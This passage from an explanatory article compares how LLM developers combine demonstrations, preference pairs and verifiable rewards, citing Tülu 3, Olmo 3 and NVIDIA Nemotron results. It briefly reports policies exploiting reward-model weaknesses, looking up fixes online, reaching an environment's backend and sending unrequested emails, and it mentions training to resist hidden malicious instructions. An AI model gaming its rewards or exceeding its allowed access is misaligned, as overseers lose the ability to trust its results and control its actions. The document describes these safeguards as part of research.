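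Efforts to catch cheating can harm honest workers. Dagens PS relays a worker's complaint that their account was closed over accusations of cheating while they were still owed $3,000. The worker denies cheating. Katya had to install monitoring software before she could start. Such software records what happens on a computer, but it can't show whether someone read both answers before choosing.

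## How do developers combine the forms in one training run?

Developers who publish their methods usually combine several forms of feedback, because each form covers tasks that the others miss. Some use them in separate stages, while others mix them in a single stage of reinforcement learning, where a program checks answers to maths problems and an LLM judge grades responses to requests for advice.

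### Tülu 3, an early published recipe

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in three stages. The models first imitated answers to about 939,000 prompts. They then learned from preference pairs with a version of DPO, using about 271,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last stage was RLVR on about 30,000 prompts, each a maths problem or a request with checkable constraints, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. A correct answer earned a reward of 10 and a wrong one earned 0.

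In the second stage, several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o, rather than human labellers, rated each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. People contributed earlier by writing some of the prompts and demonstrations, and the researchers chose the mix of data by trial and error.

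The scores below follow two of the models through the three stages (demonstrations → preferences → verifiable rewards).

| Test | 8 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
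| AlpacaEval (general prompts) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |

In the smaller model, preference training brought most of the improvement, even in maths. In the largest model, it lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points, and verifiable rewards then raised it by 7.4. The last stage, which used verifiable rewards, had a narrow effect, adding 0.4 points to the smaller model's average score and nothing to the 70-billion-parameter version's. Its gains may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks, because the training problems came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and the constraints were of the same types as in IFEval. The smaller model's safety score fell by 7.6 points in total, 5.9 of them during preference training, before any verifiable rewards were used.

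Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward on maths problems. The verifiable reward alone gave better results on GSM8K, and the combination made average scores noisier. However, training worked best when PPO's reward-predicting network started as a copy of the reward model.

Some developers avoid the problem by using only one kind of reward. The software company JetBrains used only prompts with a programmatic check in the reinforcement learning stage for its model Mellum 2. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this removes the need for a reward model, whose noise could dominate training. Developers who also want to train on requests with no checkable answer can't do this.

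### Olmo 3 and the effect of removing a stage

A year later, the same institute extended its last stage to general conversation. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list the graders for the version of the model that reasons before answering:

| Task | Prompts | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 30,186 | A program compares the final answer with a reference |
| Precise instructions | 30,186 | Programs check the constraints, and all must be met |
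| Code | 23,110 | Test cases |
| General chat | 21,387 | An LLM judge gives a score from 0 to 1, with or without a reference answer |

People still did much of the selection. The researchers removed stray maths and coding prompts from the chat data by hand. A few fictional characters appeared in hundreds of role-play requests, so they capped each character at ten requests. They tested candidate models with their own questions as well as benchmarks. But as with Tülu 3, nobody labelled preferences for the reasoning model. Each of its 200,000 preference pairs contains an answer from Qwen3 32B and one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and the researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better.

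Ettinger and colleagues then tested the 7-billion-parameter model without one of the later training stages. The average covers ten benchmarks, including the three shown.

| Stages | Average | AIME 2025 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| With preference pairs | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| With reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
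| With both | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Leaving out the preference pairs lowered scores by 2.2 points on average, and leaving out reinforcement learning lowered them by 1.4. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference between the two means little. Only reinforcement learning made the model better at following precise instructions, while preference pairs improved its coding more.

The improvement depended on the contrast between the answers in each pair. When the researchers trained an earlier version of the model to imitate only the preferred answers, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Training on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly found that edited answers helped only when paired with the originals.

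### Putting rewards on one scale

All of Olmo 3's graders return a number between 0 and 1, but this doesn't give them equal influence. Suppose four of eight merging functions pass their tests and four fail. Olmo 3's training algorithm, like Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If an LLM judge gives four chat answers 0.8 and four others 0.6, the advantages are only +0.1 and −0.1. The coding prompt therefore pushes the policy five times as hard. Dividing by the standard deviation would make the advantages +1 and −1 in both cases, but it would do the same for scores of 0.80 and 0.79, a difference that may be noise.

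When one answer earns several rewards, developers have to choose how to weight them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report by NVIDIA, gives an example from RLHF. The company trained a generative reward model on HelpSteer3, human preferences from Arena and synthetic safety data. This model compares two answers and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. Comparing every pair among the 16 answers to a prompt would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16.

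During training, the policy's reasoning kept getting longer, although the reward model was given only the final answers. NVIDIA therefore added two length terms to the reward, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Each term creates a gap of up to half a point between the shortest and the longest in the group. A response with the longest reasoning and the longest answer can therefore lose a full point relative to one with the shortest of both, which is a quarter of the range of the helpfulness scale. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer each earn another half point, but only if the response's helpfulness score is in roughly the top fifth of the group. Verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy.

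Some faults should outweigh any amount of good work. In the tool-use training described in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the reward is normally the share of required criteria met, c, minus deductions for forbidden content. If the policy also causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward becomes

R = 0.25c − 0.25

A rollout that completes the whole task but sends an unwanted email therefore earns 0, and one that meets half the criteria earns −0.125. A rollout that tries to reach the environment's backend earns −0.25.

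### When a gain in one domain costs another

When Ettinger and colleagues trained a model only on precise instructions, its IFEval score rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. Training on all four domains kept both scores high. They credit the LLM judge, whose reward kept the chat answers well formed. The mixed run also received less reward in each domain than runs on that domain alone, but did as well or better on the benchmarks, which suggests that mixing reduced over-optimisation.

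Mixing gave only partial protection. In the 32-billion-parameter version that answers without reasoning first, reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2025 score from 23.3 to 57.9 but lowered AlpacaEval from 69.7 to 59.8. In the reasoning version, extending the run from 750 to 2,300 steps raised the score on IFBench, another test of precise instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1, but AlpacaEval fell from 74.2 to 69.1, the same score as before preference training. Over the same steps, the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, so longer training doesn't lower every score outside its targets. AlpacaEval scores come from an LLM judge, so people might not have noticed the decline.

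The order of the stages also matters, and NVIDIA has changed it several times. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), training on all verifiable tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than NVIDIA's earlier approach of one stage per task. With Nano, training in a single environment often damaged other abilities beyond recovery, so NVIDIA ran a mixed RLVR stage before RLHF and another after it. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) partly returns to separate stages. Software engineering has its own stage because its rollouts are slow and would delay the shorter tasks. RLHF comes last, to improve the quality of interaction.

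A later training stage can undo what a model learned in an earlier one. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA tried RLHF on answers both with and without reasoning. This slightly improved scores on some benchmarks, but the model became so much worse at following instructions that it couldn't fully regain what it had learned from verifiable rewards. NVIDIA then limited RLHF to answers with reasoning.

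Developers often discover such losses only by testing the result. The 13-billion-parameter model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) scored lower on maths after its first RLVR pass than an earlier development version had. The Allen Institute added a pass on GSM8K's training problems and then one on MATH's. These repairs restore abilities that someone measures, so a decline in tone or tact could easily go unnoticed.

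### Training specialists and merging them

Adding more tasks to one mixed stage also leaves fewer examples from each domain in each batch, which weakens the learning signal for every domain. NVIDIA therefore added a step after the mixed stage for its 550-billion-parameter model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It trained more than ten specialised models, called teachers, and merged their abilities into one student model.

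The teachers learned from different kinds of feedback:

- Hidden tests graded the software engineering teacher. NVIDIA deleted later versions of each project and blocked downloads from GitHub, so that the policy couldn't look up the fix.
- A program graded the teacher for resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents, by checking whether it had carried out the attacker's request.
- A generative reward model graded the chat teacher. Larger policies had become better at exploiting weaknesses in reward models, so NVIDIA built a new one from Ultra itself. It can judge answers by written principles, which lets researchers target a weakness without retraining it.
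- The teacher for instructions and factual accuracy used programs and LLM judges, along with RLHF data to keep its behaviour from collapsing.

People still looked for weaknesses in the chat model after each round and collected data to address them. NVIDIA also worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 searches to answer.

To merge the teachers, the student writes an answer, and the teacher for that domain assesses every token:

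advantage = log p_teacher − log p_student

Suppose the student is writing the merging function and gives "less than" a probability of 0.5, while the coding teacher gives it 0.05. If the student writes it, the token gets an advantage of −2.30. Tokens get an advantage of about zero where the two models agree, so the correct sorting code stays as it is. The method also avoids the problem of scale, because every teacher's signal is a difference between log probabilities, whether the teacher learned from tests or from a reward model.

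| Test | Demonstrations | Mixed RLVR | After merging | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench (maths) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 62.3 | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| OmniScience (avoiding false answers) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| GDPval (office work) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 |

Some of these gains came from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Before merging, the student briefly imitated examples from the teachers' own training data. Without this step, the student scored 35.3 instead of 46.7 on GDPval after merging, and 33.0 instead of 44.4 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. That BrowseComp score was only slightly above the 31.0 it had scored before merging.

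### What closed developers disclose

According to Lambert and colleagues, as of 20 November 2024, no developer of a top-50 model on Arena's leaderboard had released the data used to train that model after the initial text prediction stage. The Allen Institute and NVIDIA now publish much of this data for their models, but open releases can still leave out the reward. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that developers typically release a research agent's model and training data without a runnable specification of the reward, so outsiders can't check whether the reward matched what the agent did.

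Less is public about the leading closed models. In 2022, OpenAI published the number of labellers and prompts it used for InstructGPT, but its 2025 account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update doesn't give the weight of each reward signal. Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI doesn't show how much human labelling goes into the company's current models.

Anthropic reportedly discussed a budget for environments, and Meta had a ranking project with Mercor, which suggests that developers still wanted both environments and rankings. This evidence is indirect, and spending doesn't show how much each contributed to the finished model.

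The published experiments can't settle that question either. Tülu 3 and the reasoning version of Olmo 3 took their preference data from models, so removing the preference-training stage doesn't measure the value of human labels. NVIDIA trained a reward model on human preferences for Nano, but the scores it published for Ultra after each stage don't isolate the effect of human feedback.
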